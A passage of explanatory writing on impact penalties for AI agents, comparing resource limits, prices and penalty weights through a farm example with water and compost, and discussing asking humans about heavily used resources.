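A limit works well together with a penalty, because once a valuable resource has its own limit, the penalty weight only has to suit the resources without one. On the farm with water and compost, suppose the owner limits water to four units and sets the penalty weight at 1. The agent would pump nine units of water, but the limit stops it at four, and it takes nine units of compost. Both amounts are exactly right, so the loss is zero.

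A price and a penalty on the same resource can together overcharge the agent. If the agent already pays 6 for each unit of water and the penalty adds another 6, it pumps nothing, and the total is 72 instead of 80. A designer who lowers the penalty's general weight to correct this also reduces the protection for everything that has no price. Leaving the priced resource out of the impact measure would be better. Insurance tolls could work the same way, with a toll for the systems named in the contract and a penalty for effects outside it.

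Questions can supply information that the penalty lacks. The agent needs to ask only about resources that its plan would use heavily. An impact penalty can keep the town's options open until somebody answers, and the agent can then replace the general weight with a value for that resource. The method of Zhang, Durfee and Singh forbids every change that the user hasn't approved. A finite penalty could be more flexible, because the agent could still use a little water while it waited for the town to reply.
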